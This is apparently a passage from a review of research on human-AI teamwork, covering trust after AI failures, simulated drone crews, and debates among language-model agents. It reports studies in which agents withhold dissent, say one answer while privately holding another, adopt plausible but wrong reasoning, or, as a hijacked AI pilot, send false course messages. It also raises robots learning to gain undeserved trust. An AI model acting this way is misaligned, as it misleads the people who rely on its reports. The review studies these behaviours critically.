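Group members may adopt an AI's wrong answer because its reasons convince them, because they give in to colleagues, because they saw it before forming their own view, or because they can't agree and need some way to decide. The final answer is the same in every case, so researchers need other evidence to tell these causes apart.

| | What happens | What would reveal it |
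|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion by reasons** | Someone repeats the AI's explanation and others find it convincing | Members give the same answer in private afterwards and apply the reason to new cases |
| **Conformity** | Members go along with a majority or a confident colleague | Members' private answers differ from the one they agreed to |
| **Anchoring** | Members see the AI's answer first and don't move far from it | Members lean towards the AI before anyone has spoken, more than people who haven't seen its answer |
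| **Tie-breaking** | Members disagree and let the AI decide | Divided groups move towards the AI, and pairs do so most |

Trouche and colleagues have good evidence that discussion persuaded people. After the Swiss students' discussions, 31 of the 55 people whose groups had found the right answer solved two new problems alone. The correct answer to one of these was "cannot be determined", so they could not have solved both by repeating "yes".

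Persuasion can spread errors too. Stasser and Titus asked people for their views in private after the discussion, and support for B, the weaker candidate, had also grown in these private answers. Few of them can have been just going along with the group. They had heard plenty of accurate reasons to prefer B and too few of the reasons to prefer A. The retired man who voted for the Austrian job-prediction system while saying he hadn't changed his mind is a clearer example of conformity.

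In the crime-prediction experiment, tie-breaking fits the numbers best, although the chat logs also contain examples of persuasion and giving in. Anchoring can't easily explain why groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did, because individuals also saw its prediction first, though only groups had a reminder of it in the chat. To measure how much each contributed, researchers would need every member's private answer before the advice, after the advice and after the discussion, but the experiment recorded none of these.

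### Several operators and one misleading cue

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, offer some evidence on anchoring. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and looked down from a simulated drone in dusk-like light, pressing a button to classify each object as a target or not. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show an AI's classification. A fast AI coloured the marker at once and was right 78% of the time, while a slow one took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

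People working alone were right 87.1% of the time with the fast AI and 90.3% with the slow one when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own view before the AI could influence it.

That is plausible, but people had only 2.5 seconds to respond. Some may have pressed the button before the slow AI's colour appeared, and so had no misleading advice to resist. The AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, and the researchers report no results for people working without either AI.

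The team results are simulated, and the operators never worked together or discussed anything. The researchers combined the operators' recorded answers by computer for every possible team of two, four, six and eight people, weighting the answers according to response time. When the AI was wrong, the simulated teams of eight were right 74.1% of the time with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues conclude that the fast AI caused people to make the same mistakes, which larger teams couldn't correct, while errors under the slow AI were varied enough to cancel out.

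Simple majority voting alone does not explain the perfect score. For every team of eight to win a majority vote on an object, at least 14 of the 17 operators (82%) would have to classify it correctly, and on average only 61.1% did. The score must also depend on how the simulation weighted response times or treated missed responses. It is based on very few objects, since each operator saw about 150 objects with the slow AI, which was wrong on about 15 of them. The researchers cite more than 11.7 million simulated team decisions, but these reuse at most 5,100 real responses. The method description is also inconsistent about whether all the blocks were equally demanding.

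The experiment gives some reason to think that immediate advice is harder to resist, but it doesn't show whether operators who could talk would have corrected one another.

### Over-reliance in a simulated population

People also learn how to use an AI by watching colleagues use it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) used a simulation to explore how this might spread over-reliance. In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated users could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. They judged the AI by the results, but they found out how good an answer really was only when they checked it, and unchecked answers tended to look better than they were.

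Biswas focused on hard tasks and a poor AI, and measured over-reliance by how often users accepted an answer unchecked and how wrong that answer was. When users learned only from their own experience and their neighbours' results, over-reliance stayed at about 0.30, whatever the shape of the network that connected them. Their levels of trust became more alike, but the average hardly moved, since an average stays the same when everyone shifts towards it. But when users copied opinions instead of learning from results, well-connected users who started out cautious made the whole population somewhat more careful.

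Next, Biswas made users more inclined to accept an answer unchecked the more their neighbours had done so. Each user's preference for doing this rose by *s* × *π*, where *π* is the share of neighbours who accepted an answer unchecked in the previous round, weighted by their influence, and *s* is the strength of the effect. As *s* increased from 0 to 0.6, the share of decisions in which users checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%, and over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52.

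That increase follows almost directly from the assumption that people find unchecked use more attractive when others do it. Exchanging experience was not enough to cause the increase, which is a more informative result. In a real office, it would be hard to separate the effect of exchanging experience from the effect of seeing others skip checks, since a colleague who says the AI has been reliable lately may also be showing that nobody checks it.

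Biswas also compared ways to reverse the decline, starting from a population in which users checked only 4% of the time. Making checking easier raised this to 12%. Making other people's checking visible raised it to 100%, but in that test, seeing others check influenced users more than three times as strongly as seeing them not check. When seeing others check had a weaker influence, the recovery was only partial. Biswas proposes an experiment with real users that would vary whether they see others checking the AI or accepting its answers unchecked.

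## How do teams work with an AI after it has failed?

The trivia teams could mute an AI that kept giving wrong answers. Many teams have to keep working with theirs because it does a job that nobody else can do. How well they perform after it fails is separate from how much they trust it. Trust is the belief that a teammate will help when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. They measure performance by whether the team gets the job done.

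### Flying with an AI pilot that fails

Researchers based mainly at Arizona State University, including Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and Nathan McNeese, have studied such teams in a simulator. A crew of three flies a drone over a series of targets and photographs them. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot the speed and altitude limits for the next target. The pilot agrees on a speed and altitude with the photographer, who takes the picture and reports whether it is good enough. The three crew members communicate only by text chat.

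The participants playing the navigator and photographer believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a researcher in another room following a script. The researcher used a restricted vocabulary like that of a real AI pilot from an earlier experiment. This setup let the researchers make the pilot fail in the same way for every crew. Current language models understand far more than that vocabulary allowed, so the experiments are better evidence of how people cope with a failing AI than of how often AIs fail.

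Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, put 30 crews through failures that included these:

| Failure | What went wrong | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost display | The photographer or the pilot could no longer see flight information | Send the missing information from another member's screen |
| Broken link | The photographer could not send messages to the pilot | Pass messages through the navigator |
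| Misunderstanding | The pilot kept asking for information it already had, or flew at the wrong speed and altitude | Keep sending the right information until the pilot understood |
| Cyberattack | The pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while its messages named the correct one | Notice the real course and report it |

The researchers scored each failure as "overcome" or "not overcome". A crew overcame a failure if it got around the problem and took a good photo within a time limit, which varied from five and a half to ten minutes. The score shows whether the crew corrected the result, but not whether it understood the fault or used the pilot differently afterwards. For example, a crew could overcome a misunderstanding by resending the same message until it worked.

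In an earlier experiment, 22 crews faced similar failures over ten 40-minute missions. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports that the crews overcame 65% of the equipment failures and 64% of the pilot's failures, but only 41% of crews overcame the cyberattack. The pilot's false messages probably made the attack harder to spot. The attack also came only once, in the last ten minutes of the last mission, so crews were tired and had no earlier attack to learn from.

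Crews had to respond to these failures in opposite ways. When the pilot misunderstood a message, they had to keep talking to it or lose the photo. During the cyberattack, it was a mistake to believe the pilot. More trust might help a crew persist through a misunderstanding, but it would make them slower to notice a hijacking. No single level of trust is right for both, so crews also have to work out what kind of failure they are facing.

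### Training for trust and training for performance

Johnson and colleagues tested two ways of preparing crews for a pilot that fails. Ten crews received each kind of preparation, and another ten received standard training.

In *calibration training*, crews learned that the AI pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. During a practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted the crew to resend their message. The aim was to lower crews' expectations so that later failures would not discourage them.

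In *coordination training*, the pilot set an example during the practice mission by waiting 20 seconds instead of 60 before sending or requesting information. Slides also explained what each member could see and encouraged everyone to share it.

Johnson and colleagues found that crews with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than crews with standard training (p = 0.024), while all three groups did about equally well with equipment failures. The researchers had instead expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. Crews with calibration training performed no better than those with standard training, but by the end they agreed more strongly than either other group that they had trusted the pilot.

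Calibration training preserved more trust than the other training, but only the other training improved performance. The evidence for both findings is thin. Each crew faced only three of the pilot's own failures, which makes about 30 attempts per group. The difference in trust appeared on a single question, and there was no reliable difference on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill. The higher trust also doesn't show that calibration training improved calibration, because trust is well calibrated only if it matches how reliable the pilot is.

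The better-performing crews also communicated differently. The researchers divided the number of times members volunteered information by the number of times they asked for it, so 30 updates and 20 requests would score 1.5. Crews with coordination training had a higher ratio than both other groups across the five missions, although the pilot had set its example only during practice. Members seem to have learned to send information before anyone asked. The slides may have contributed, and the higher ratio may partly result from success, because a crew that clears up a misunderstanding quickly repeats fewer requests.

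*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on aviation research, reports that crews with an AI member are worse than all-human crews at forming a shared understanding of unexpected events. It attributes this to AIs being poor at anticipating and coordinating. If that is right, people can partly compensate by volunteering information the AI doesn't ask for.

### Misunderstanding an AI or a person

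When a pilot keeps asking for the altitude, the team can tell that something is wrong, but if the pilot has misunderstood and flies at the wrong altitude, the team can't tell until somebody checks. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, studied a similar contrast between partners who leave something out and partners who are vague.

In one study, 126 people each planned a series of astronomy columns and wrote a 500-word article with a partner. Some worked with an AI built on the language model DeepSeek, and the others with a trained human assistant who they thought was another participant. The researchers planted misunderstandings in the partner's messages. Some were omissions, where the partner replied to only part of a proposal, and others were ambiguous messages like "You should know what I mean".

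In the paper's results, ambiguous messages damaged trust, people's sense of how well they had communicated and the quality of the work more than omissions did. A plausible reason is that people can see that an answer is missing and ask for it, whereas two partners can read an ambiguous message differently and carry on. Ambiguity damaged trust and communication more when the partner was an AI than when it was a human, though the extra damage to trust was very small. The difference in work quality between AI and human partners could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

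But the paper contradicts itself on the main point. Its abstract attributes the loss of trust to the AI's omissions, while its results and discussion attribute it to ambiguity. It also describes the experiment in two incompatible ways. In one, everyone encountered both kinds of misunderstanding and then filled in a single questionnaire, so their answers could not show which kind had lowered their trust. In the other, the researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions. Until Chen and Zhang clear this up, the study is weak evidence that ambiguity does more harm than omission.

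### Explaining what happened

An AI can also lose people's trust without making a mistake. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people each play a firefighting game with one simulated robot. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was helping someone evacuate the building, but the player couldn't see it doing this. Half of the players received the message "I'm busy," and the other half learned that the robot had to help someone get out first. In both cases, the robot was available again after 30 seconds.

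| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but players who received it had regained almost all of their trust by the end. The gap between the two groups was then statistically significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and only later think through the reason for it.

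By contrast, a longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, provides little evidence that the explanation helped. Trust fell by 6.35 points among players who got the curt message and by 5.79 among those who got the explanation. The researchers emphasise that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The curt message, "I'm busy", was also a rude reply to a colleague in a burning building, so some of the benefit may have come from the explanation being more considerate, whatever reason it gave.

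The experiment shows how trust recovered but not whether the players fought fires any better. It also can't show whether they had good reasons to trust the robot. The explanation was true, but players couldn't check it, and it would presumably have restored trust just as well if it had been false and the robot had been stuck in a corridor.

In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. A single error substantially reduced their trust. An explanation afterwards helped restore it, and there was some evidence that trust ended up higher than before the error. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

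Trusting an AI more after its mistake has been explained could be sensible if the explanation taught people when its advice was likely to be wrong, since they could then rely on it more safely the rest of the time. If the explanation only gave a plausible account of one mistake, people trusted the AI more even though they had just learned that it was less reliable than they had thought.

### How much trust is enough?

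Returning to full trust makes sense when the AI did nothing wrong, as with the robot that was evacuating someone, or when somebody has fixed the fault. Otherwise, a team that trusted the AI because they had never seen it fail would have to ignore the evidence of the error to trust it as much as before.

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that teams should aim for "satisficing" trust, or trust that is good enough for the task at hand. They divide trust into beliefs about a teammate's capability, predictability and integrity, and point out that the amount a team needs changes during a mission. People might trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building but not to let it choose between continuing the search and helping a civilian escape.

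If people's trust in a robot is too low for the task, a team can try to raise it, for instance with an explanation. The team can also reduce the trust the task needs by giving a person more control over the robot or by giving the task to someone else. If the robot is poorly suited to the task, it may be better to lower people's trust in it. Much research on trust repair covers only how to raise trust.

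A simple calculation shows why the same AI can deserve different treatment on different tasks. Suppose *p* is the chance that the AI's output is wrong, *L* is the time a team loses if it misses the error, and *c* is the time a check takes. If a check always catches the error, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a missed error wastes ten minutes, and a check takes one minute. Skipping the check wastes half a minute on average, so the team should skip it. If a failure shows that the AI is actually wrong 20% of the time, skipping the check wastes two minutes on average, so the team should start checking. The team should also check an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time if a missed error would waste 100 minutes. In both cases, the team can keep using the AI without persuading itself that the AI is reliable again.

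The proposal is hard to carry out. Someone has to judge how much trust is enough, and a team that has seen only a few errors can't estimate *p* very well. Handing control to a person works only if that person can do the job, and in the aircraft crews neither the navigator nor the photographer could fly. Webb and Hunt also want robots to estimate people's trust during a mission, from signs such as how closely they move together or where they look, and adapt their behaviour to that trust. A robot that can do this could also learn to gain trust it doesn't deserve. Webb and Hunt partly address this by saying that human members should keep responsibility for decisions about values, but a team could still misjudge the robot's competence.

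The argument is still persuasive because it focuses on what people should let the AI do rather than how they feel about it. A team can decide that an AI pilot may choose the airspeed but that the navigator should confirm every change of course, without having to trust the AI in general.

### When the AI corrects a person

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied whom people trust after seeing an AI correct a human colleague's mistake. In a simulation made of screenshots and messages, 157 people played a student choosing courses with an adviser's help. Some encountered no problems, while others had an adviser who failed to notice that a course was invalid. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI that found it, or received a warning from an AI monitoring the conversation.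 Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

In this case, performance recovered completely but trust did not. People who saw the adviser miss the problem rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and goodwill, and were less willing to use the adviser again. Catching the mistake did not earn the AI more trust; people trusted it about as much as they did when the adviser made no mistake.

The drop in trust tended to be smallest when the AI monitored the conversation automatically and largest when there was no AI, but these differences could be due to chance. The AI was right every time it stepped in. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why ratings of it varied so little.

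In a second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine being patients while they watched a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot. When the researchers analysed both experiments together, they again found that an expert's mistake lowered trust in the expert but had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI. In the medical setting, however, people also thought the technician was more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help.

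If experts expect to lose standing whenever an AI visibly corrects them, they may avoid asking it to check their work, even though teams need those checks. Automatic checks would remove that choice, and the ultrasound results suggest that patients may not think less of an expert whose work is checked automatically. However, an automatic AI will sometimes wrongly correct an expert, and neither experiment tested whether people would then side with the expert or lose trust in them. The participants were also clients who couldn't judge the work themselves, and colleagues who know how hard the job is might be more forgiving.

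### Does distrust spread?

In the advising and ultrasound experiments, a person's mistake mainly lowered trust in that person. Across both experiments, an expert's error did not significantly lower trust in the expert and AI as a team. But each participant worked alone, judging a simulated consultation. The firefighting, writing and financial-advice experiments also tested people one at a time, with an AI or a scripted partner. Only the aircraft experiments had people working together, so only they could show whether distrust spreads between team members.

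McNeese and colleagues gave the 22 crews a trust questionnaire after the fourth and tenth missions. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. The researchers then sorted 20 of the crews into low, medium and high performers, partly by how many failures they had overcome. In the low-performing crews, the two human members also trusted each other less. They averaged 4.00 when rating whether they wished for a good way to keep an eye on their human teammate, compared with 2.50 in the high-performing crews. They were also less willing to admit their mistakes to each other, which would make the next error harder to correct.

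There are simpler explanations for the distrust between teammates than that it spread from the AI. Some crews may have done badly because one member was careless, and the other noticed. Or repeated failure may have lowered people's trust in everyone involved. All the crews experienced failures, so the study cannot compare them with crews whose pilot worked properly. The link between performance and trust in the pilot was weak. McNeese and colleagues write that low performers trusted the pilot less than both other groups did, but on the one question they report about this, low performers differed reliably only from the medium performers. The paper is also inconsistent about which end of its five-point scale meant "strongly agree", and these interpretations are correct only if it was 5.

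Both human members also saw the same pilot fail, so each could have lost trust in it without any influence from the other. To find out whether distrust spreads, researchers would have to let only one member see the AI fail, then measure the other's trust before and after the two talked. They would also need to record whether any warning one gave the other was deserved. A navigator who correctly tells the photographer that the pilot ignores altitude messages spreads distrust, but also passes on a fact the photographer needs.

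## What changes when a team includes several AIs?

A team with several AIs can compare their answers, and one AI may catch another's mistake. But the AIs may also make the same mistake, and people may take their agreement as proof that the answer is right. Some studies test people who work with several AIs. Much of the rest of the research tests only AI agents that discuss questions with one another.

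### One person and a panel of AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people on a Japanese crowdwork platform. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o turned the model's reasons into a short explanation. Before seeing advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

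On the income task, people with three AIs ended up 73.7% accurate, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, three AIs raised the typical score from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no reliable difference to predictions about reoffending, and five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

The gain from three AIs could have come from the majority being right more often than any one AI, rather than from people judging the advice better. This is possible even though some of the AIs' errors must have overlapped because they learned from the same data.

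Agreement within the panel strongly affected whether people followed it. The table covers panels of three and treats the majority's answer as the advice.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched from a wrong answer to right advice** | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |
| **Kept a right answer against wrong advice** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
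| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

When one AI dissented, people were much better at keeping their right answers, but they also rejected more right advice. Overall, when people initially disagreed with the majority, they ended up right slightly less often with a dissenter than without one (for instance, 48% against 57% on the dating task), though most of these gaps could be due to chance.

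The yes-or-no format may explain why. When two AIs disagreed with a participant and the third AI disagreed with those two, the third had to agree with the participant. Similarly, one AI sometimes supported a mistake by the trivia teams that Gor and colleagues studied. A dissenting AI might have a different effect if it could suggest a third answer.

In panels of five, a single dissenting AI had a less consistent effect. People predicting reoffending switched to the majority's answer 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed and 38% when one dissented. However, one dissenter did not reliably change how often people kept a right answer on any of the three tasks. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy on any task.

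Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed. The AIs probably agreed more often on easy cases, where following them made sense, so the ease of those cases may explain some of the effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* offers a cleaner test, using an AI that combines several types of input. Showing people the separate result for each type made them follow the advice more often when the results agreed, even though agreement did not predict whether the AI was right. When the results conflicted, showing them had no effect.

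Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study gave different reasons for following a panel of AIs. One wrote of a majority, "I felt I had to go along", while another described treating the AIs' answers as a vote. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not measurably change how often people followed them.

### A scientist and five agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* describes three sessions at an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, in which one scientist and five AI agents mapped how tiny particles had packed together in a thin film. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks. Four specialist agents operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next, and wrote reports with live plots. The sessions lasted more than 50 hours in total.

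The researchers kept all 4,794 messages between the scientist and the agents and among the agents themselves, and an auditing agent later reviewed them. For each correction, it looked for the message that introduced the error, the message that first caught it and the message that reported a fix. A link counted only if at least two of three separate checks by a language model confirmed it. The three sessions had 392 corrections in total.

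| | Introduced the error | Caught it first | Reported the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |
| No separate message | 36 | – | 247 |

In 146 of the 247 cases without a separate fix, only a mistaken belief had to change. In another 89, the message that pointed out the error also reported the repair.

In the study, 59% to 68% of corrections, depending on the session, involved two or more participants. The scientist did not necessarily take part in most corrections, because this figure includes cases where one agent made the error and another caught or fixed it. At least two agents were involved in 40% to 55% of corrections. In about a third of cases, whoever introduced the error also caught it.

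Identical models can evidently correct one another when one has seen something the other hasn't, even though they may share blind spots. The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.8 but had different information. In the second session, the lead agent had a smaller working memory, and the software had to condense its contents 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialists caught 51% of the errors in that session, including many false statements by the lead agent about the specialists' own programs.

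The scientist and the agents tended to notice different errors. The agents compared claims with files, code and calibration data. They caught the scientist naming the wrong data folder, giving a value that was off by a factor of ten, and saying that the team had collected no data when the files were on the disk. The scientist more often noticed when a plot made no physical sense. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of structure. In another, the analysis had assigned orientations to patterns with no valid peak.

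One error shows why the team needed both kinds of check. The scientist wanted to allow measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Rereading the setting would not have exposed the fault, because the setting was right but the program wasn't applying it properly. The agent that chose the measurements corrected the code.

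### What an audit record adds

A record like this can help a team find the cause of an error and adjust its methods. After the grid error, for example, a team could start checking where the instrument has measured instead of asking an agent to confirm the setting. The audit also links decisions to the findings behind them, so if a finding turns out to be wrong, the team could look up the decisions that relied on it and reconsider them.

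The X-ray paper cites work by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who found that failures by AI systems doing research were often hard to detect from the final manuscript and much easier to detect with the full record and code. But the auditing agent ran after the X-ray sessions had ended, so it couldn't help this team recover during them.

The audit also can't show how good the team was at catching errors, because it includes only the errors that somebody caught. The share of corrections that involved several participants doesn't prove that collaboration improved recovery either, because when six participants divide up the work, the one who notices a fault will often not be the one responsible for the faulty program. A comparison with a smaller team might show whether it did, but the researchers had only three sessions, with one scientist, one instrument and one set of agents.

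A language model did the audit, so the individual links are uncertain too. In samples of the reconstructed chains, a human annotator confirmed 62% to 86%, and two models from another company confirmed 79% to 94%. Among the corrections that both outside models confirmed, 58% to 70% still involved two or more participants, so the main result holds.

### Do AI agents correct one another?

The X-ray agents had separate jobs and information. Most research on AI agents correcting one another uses a simpler setup called multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. No people take part, so the results don't show how human teams behave.

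An agent that changes its answer after a debate may not have learned anything from the others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies disagreed, they changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to another agent's answer once the agents could see one another's choices. Of these 960 changes, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

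The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at the start and 77.35% of the time afterwards, whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read each other's full reasoning.

Hao and colleagues also tested how flawed explanations spread between agents. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one other agent. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% when it came with plausible but wrong reasons. The same reasons raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus, both newer models. Longer messages may account for some of this, but length alone doesn't persuade every model. Compared with simply claiming that a wrong answer was correct, padding it with text that solved nothing made GPT-4o more likely to accept it and DeepSeek less likely.

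A lone agent with the right answer seldom persuades the others. GPT-4o ended up right 14% of the time when one of four other agents was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. By contrast, when the Swiss students discussed a logic problem, one member who had solved it was almost always enough for the group to get it right. The agents had different questions from the students and only one round to respond, but their behaviour looks more like following a majority than like "truth wins".

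Smaller models can do even worse. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of each of three small models, on hard arithmetic problems and on science and logic questions. After reading the others' reasoning, agents abandoned right answers 6.9% to 70.0% of the time, depending on the model and the test, and corrected wrong answers 8.0% to 18.9% of the time. In all six comparisons, the group scored lower after debating than after each agent revised its work alone, though not all of these differences were statistically reliable. In the worst case, the group got 20.7% of the arithmetic problems right after debating, compared with 48.3% after revising alone, although at least one agent had the right answer to 53% of them.

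For one model, groups scored lower on the arithmetic problems when they debated by reading one another's reasoning (58.8%) than when they read reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%).

In one comparison, agents in a debate gave up 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Comparing these rates directly can make the debate look more useful than it is, because they are percentages of different totals. If 60% of the answers were right to begin with, the agents would lose 7.7 right answers in every 100 answers and gain 7.6. At the same rates, agents that started with more right answers would lose more of them and have fewer wrong ones to correct.

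Stronger models don't reliably keep a team of AIs from agreeing on a wrong answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents often agreed with bad reasoning instead of challenging it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority stayed right over 97% of the time, but models differed widely in how often they abandoned an incorrect majority's answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models adopted an invented consensus more often as the number of supposed participants rose to five, with little change between five and ten.

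When Hao and colleagues prompted the agents most likely to switch answers to think more independently, those agents made fewer good switches as well as fewer bad ones, and accuracy did not improve. Similarly, a dissenting AI made people reject both good and bad advice. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) attributes the problem to the debate format, in which every agent sees all the answers but none has to find the error in a particular one.

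### When agents hide their disagreement

Agents can also keep quiet about a right answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of when this stops a group from recovering. They start from the worst case, in which almost every agent is wrong and a few are right. In each round, an agent that is right sees a wrong majority and either hides its view or states it. Three quantities determine what happens next:

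- *c* is the chance that the agent withholds its view and repeats the majority's answer.
- *a* is the chance that, having repeated that answer, the agent also adopts it privately.
- *γ* is the net number of agents that one openly stated right answer wins over, after allowing for the chance that the speaker changes to the wrong answer.

Stating the right answer adds (1 − *c*) × *γ* to the minority, and hiding it removes *c* × *a*. The minority grows only if the first amount is larger, which means that

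*c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

Suppose *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5. The threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. If agents withhold their views 40% of the time, the gain is 0.36 and the loss is 0.20, so the right answer spreads. If they withhold 70% of the time, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so it disappears. If agents never come to believe what they pretend to believe, *a* is zero and the group can recover at any withholding rate below 100%. But if reconsidering is no more likely to lead to the right answer than to the wrong one, *γ* is zero or negative, and the group can't recover even if agents never withhold their views.

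Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with a hidden profile. Teams of five agents, all running on the same model, played a hiring panel choosing between two candidates. A shared briefing contained three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. Most agents also had three private findings, two of which favoured the stronger candidate. These agents therefore saw four points for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, so they started out favouring the wrong one. In each of three rounds, every agent announced a recommendation and could reveal one private finding. The researchers separately asked each agent for its private answer.

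The researchers ran the test with nine language models and three sets of instructions. Agents withheld their views least when told to be honest and most when told that the team valued agreement. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its threshold, the less the team gained from discussion. A follow-up with four models suggests that withholding was a cause of the smaller gains. When the researchers forced agents always to repeat the majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared. Forcing them never to do so helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

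Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they were more likely to privately adopt the majority's answer, which lowered their threshold. They also tended to share findings that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the findings the team needed and gained more from discussion. The newer models also gained more from discussion when reasoning was switched off.

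The results support the general pattern better than the exact threshold. Teams recovered from a wrong majority more often than the equation predicts, because agents shared useful facts and the equation includes only opinions. The pattern held on two of three other sets of problems and was unclear on the third. The researchers also acknowledge that an agent's "private" answer may not be a belief it holds. Instructions can make a model appear very hypocritical. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents assigned a dissenting belief and told to fit in conformed roughly 55% to 65% of the time, whether the group had 10 members or 40.

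The same equation could in principle describe people, who also hide their disagreement, but Mansuri and colleagues measured its quantities only in language models.

### Replaying human discussions with agents

If agents discussed problems as people do, researchers could use them to predict how human teams would respond to an error. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether they do, using recorded online discussions of Wason's card puzzle. For each of 100 human groups, Shao created a group of agents and gave each agent the answer that one participant had chosen before the discussion. The agents then held their own discussion. They ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering.

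The agents agreed far more often than the people did. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while nearly all the agents did, so the fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every person took part. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of these human groups, 85.2% of the chat-mode groups and 95.6% of the reasoning groups. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but another comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, produced almost identical gaps.

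Agreement was a poor sign that the agents were right. On the original puzzle, 84% of the reasoning groups agreed on the right cards and 12% on wrong ones. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. The reasoning groups still agreed almost every time, but 74.0% agreed on a wrong answer and only 24.7% on the right one. The agents may have recognised the famous version of the puzzle, or the new wording may have been harder to follow.

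Shao also ran the original puzzle without letting the agents see one another's messages. In chat mode, 31% of the groups still agreed, and 4.7% agreed on a wrong answer. When the agents could read the messages, 87% agreed and 32% agreed on a wrong answer. Among the groups of reasoning agents, 91% agreed without seeing messages, always on the right answer. When they could read the messages, all the groups agreed, but 11.7% settled on a wrong answer.

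In a small test with no right answer, Shao used agents to replay a classroom discussion in which 20 students, in five groups, debated the ethics of using AI in hiring. This time the agents made the opposite mistake and stayed closer to their starting opinions than the students had. Researchers therefore can't make simulated groups realistic just by assuming that real people would agree less.

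## Does a critic or a second opinion help a team question the AI?

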